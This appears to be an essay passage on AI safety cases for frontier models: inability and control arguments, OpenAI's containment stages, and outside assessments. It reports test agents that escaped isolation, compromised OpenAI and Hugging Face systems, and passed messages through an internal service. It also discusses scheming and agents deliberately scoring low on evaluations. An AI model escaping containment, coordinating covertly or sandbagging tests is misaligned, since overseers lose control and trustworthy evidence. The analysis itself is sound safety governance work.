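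A test can also miss a dangerous capability by chance, and an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A test with 20 attempts would record no successes about two times in three, and the developer might conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. Someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

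The template is weakest on novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into familiar and novel ones, which covers every attack by definition. But every unforeseen attack then counts as novel, and no one can design a test for it. The claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk therefore rests on evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary.

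Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument to connect them. This gap matters because a good monitoring plan shows that a developer may notice an attack, but not that an attack is unlikely or that the damage will be small. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two defeaters here: harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model it is selling. A developer also can't effectively withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

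### When the model does have the ability

An inability argument works only while the model is weak enough. In biology, developers were already struggling to make one in 2025. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. An inability argument has to rule this out, even when there is no proof that the models could provide such help.

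In cybersecurity, the inability argument has failed for at least one model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Better proxy tasks can't make an inability argument work for a model like this. The 2024 template is still useful for weaker models, and as a record of how developers reasoned when their models were less capable.

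For Astra, a developer needs a control or trustworthiness argument, and both are harder to make. A control argument depends on safeguards that people are trying to get around. Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could bypass models' safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards. If four layers each independently miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten still gets through. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers got through several layers by designing an attack to break each one.

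A trustworthiness argument depends on how the model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, on *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. A new training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Even at 0.5%, a model carrying out a million comparable tasks a day would scheme in 5,000 of them.

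The capability level also affects when safeguards are needed. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Goemans and colleagues designed their template for release decisions. Feakins and colleagues criticise most safety-case research on frontier AI for the same focus. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because the planes didn't crash in tests.

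### What developers do now

OpenAI accepted much of this criticism in September 2026, at least in writing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult.

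In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, there are three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
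| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, OpenAI's internal messages and its source code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever its users connect it to | The same training and filters, plus investigations of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it doesn't think training alone can yet prevent harm. It has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

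The speed of the switch is only part of the problem. On 20 September, a research model used a gap in its containment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have helped very little. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which would help much more.

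The people who review these decisions mostly work for OpenAI or sit on its board. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This is better than having the team that built a model approve it alone, but everyone involved belongs to an organisation that wants to release the model. The British armed forces, by contrast, now have a separate regulator for military aircraft.

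Outsiders can read the *system card* that OpenAI publishes with a new model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on threat models, tests of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement, and safeguards. These are much the same elements as in the template, and a critic could try to assemble them into an argument and look for gaps.

Developers also have a legal reason to publish. OpenAI (2026) says the governance framework it released in May shows how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

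By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues had counted at least 12 company frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most describe which capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Several leading developers referred to safety cases, but Bengio and colleagues found that adoption was limited and that people still disputed whether the method suited general-purpose AI. They also cite research showing that even leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. OpenAI has since changed its approach, partly because of an incident in one of its own evaluations.

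### The test that got out

Goemans and colleagues treat an evaluation as a source of evidence, but in July 2026 an evaluation at OpenAI became a hazard. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

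The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's incident report describes how they used an internal software service as a message board and as a route to the internet. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

The claims in the 2024 safety case template are all about the model after release, so they don't cover whether the test itself is safe to run. An escape during testing can do more damage when the ability under test is more dangerous and when testers try harder to bring it out. A developer therefore needs a separate argument that the model will be contained during the evaluation, and has to make it before seeing the results.

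The incident also casts doubt on what such tests measure. If 100 agents share notes and all fail, the developer has something closer to one large group attempt than 100 separate failures, and calculations that assume independent attempts no longer apply. An agent that understands the scoring may also aim for a particular score instead of solving the task as an attacker would.

If agents cheat their way to a high score, the developer will overestimate their ability, which is wasteful but fairly safe. The greater risk is that they learn to score low, because the developer may then release a dangerous model believing it is harmless. The message board doesn't show that any agent tried to fail. But agents that can share notes could also share what they learn about a test, so a developer would have to rule out such sharing before relying on a low score.

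The escape was better evidence of the models' ability than the exercises were. Success on proxy tasks may not carry over to a real, defended system, but here it did. A developer that wrote a safety case afterwards would have to include the incident as a defeater, even if every official test score was below the threshold.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

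### Should the case cover only catastrophes?

Most safety cases for frontier models deal with very large harms. Feakins and colleagues quote one influential definition that refers to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and ask how hazards below such a threshold are handled. For example, a model might flatter its users so persistently that several hundred people with delusions become convinced they are right and stop taking their medication. This is plainly serious, but a safety case about catastrophes could leave it out.

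Ibrahim Habli and other researchers at York take a broader approach in their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. It combines in one case an argument that using a system is ethically acceptable, based on PRAISE, and arguments that the system and the AI model inside it are safe. If a hospital wanted a frontier model to summarise what patients tell Dora, a case limited to catastrophes might show that the model won't help anyone build a weapon. Under the BIG approach, the hospital would also have to consider patients whose symptoms the model summarises wrongly, and clinicians who are blamed for the errors.

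This suits the hospital better than the model's developer, which may not know about Dora. The hospital and developer could divide the work, as Ufonia and its hospitals might, but a small hospital has little power to make a large AI company report changes to its model.

There are good reasons to keep a safety case narrow. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought a case covering every risk over a frontier model's lifetime wasn't feasible. A finished argument about cyberattacks may be more useful than an unfinished one about every risk. A long document can also hide the worst hazard. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case listed the fatal fire risk, but nobody analysed it properly.

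However, the decision still involves ethics even if the document leaves it out. Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody else has weighed the benefits and set an acceptable level of risk. That person has to decide, for example, whether cheaper programming help for millions of people justifies a slightly higher chance of an attack on a water company, some of whose customers will never use the model. PRAISE at least requires a written answer to this question about people who bear risk without benefit. A developer could keep its technical case narrow and publish this reasoning alongside it.

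The worked example by Feakins, Habli and colleagues has a narrower scope than the BIG argument. Its top goal is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers two hazards: help with weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. However, it covers a longer period than the BIG argument, with evidence from development, release and later use.

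Safety cases also have difficulty with extinction risk. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, then any chance of it, however small, is an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the ALARP principle helps, because it lets a developer stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite risk, so ALARP, taken literally, would forbid a release as long as any further precaution, including not releasing the model, could lower the chance of extinction. Developers need either a finite value for the harm or a maximum probability that they will accept, and neither is easy to defend to people who had no say in choosing it.

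### Reusable templates and outside checks

Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, want to save teams from inventing a new structure for each AI safety case. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case can use, then combine them into templates for four recurring problems: abilities that emerge only in testing, tests with no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

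The template for tests with no right answer is probably the most widely useful, because it lets a team argue that an AI system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Officials can disagree about which bid is best, so there may be no correct answer to check the system against, but a team can still compare it with the existing process. However, nobody may ever have certified that process. Amsterdam compared its fraud model with caseworkers who turned out to be biased themselves, so being no worse than them would have been a low standard.

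Templates make safety cases quicker to write and easier to compare, but also easier to complete without thinking. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into fixed rules. Ideally, a template would require each team to add at least one hazard or defeater specific to its own system.

Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of approved cases and a "validator", which government bodies or accredited outsiders would use to check whether a case is complete and its evidence genuine. This would be a form of *third-party assurance*, in which someone other than the developer or the buyer examines the claims made about a system. Regulators could use the registry to see that ten companies all rely on the same doubtful test. An assessor also has to judge whether the tests brought out a model's full capabilities, which is harder than checking that a case is complete and requires access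 to the model, the test records and the people who ran the tests.

OpenAI began an early trial of this kind of access in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. The on-site work and discussions with employees are improvements on the Nimrod case, in which QinetiQ signed off the work without reading the reports.

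The pilot is too new to have shown whether outsiders catch mistakes that OpenAI's own reviewers miss. OpenAI could find out by having both groups assess the same model separately and publishing each group's findings before the two discuss them. It could also ask the outsiders to write the strongest case *against* releasing the model. Feakins and colleagues are wary of such "risk cases", partly because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them as a replacement for safety cases. But an opposing case written alongside OpenAI's own would counter confirmation bias, and OpenAI's leaders would have to answer it before approving the release.
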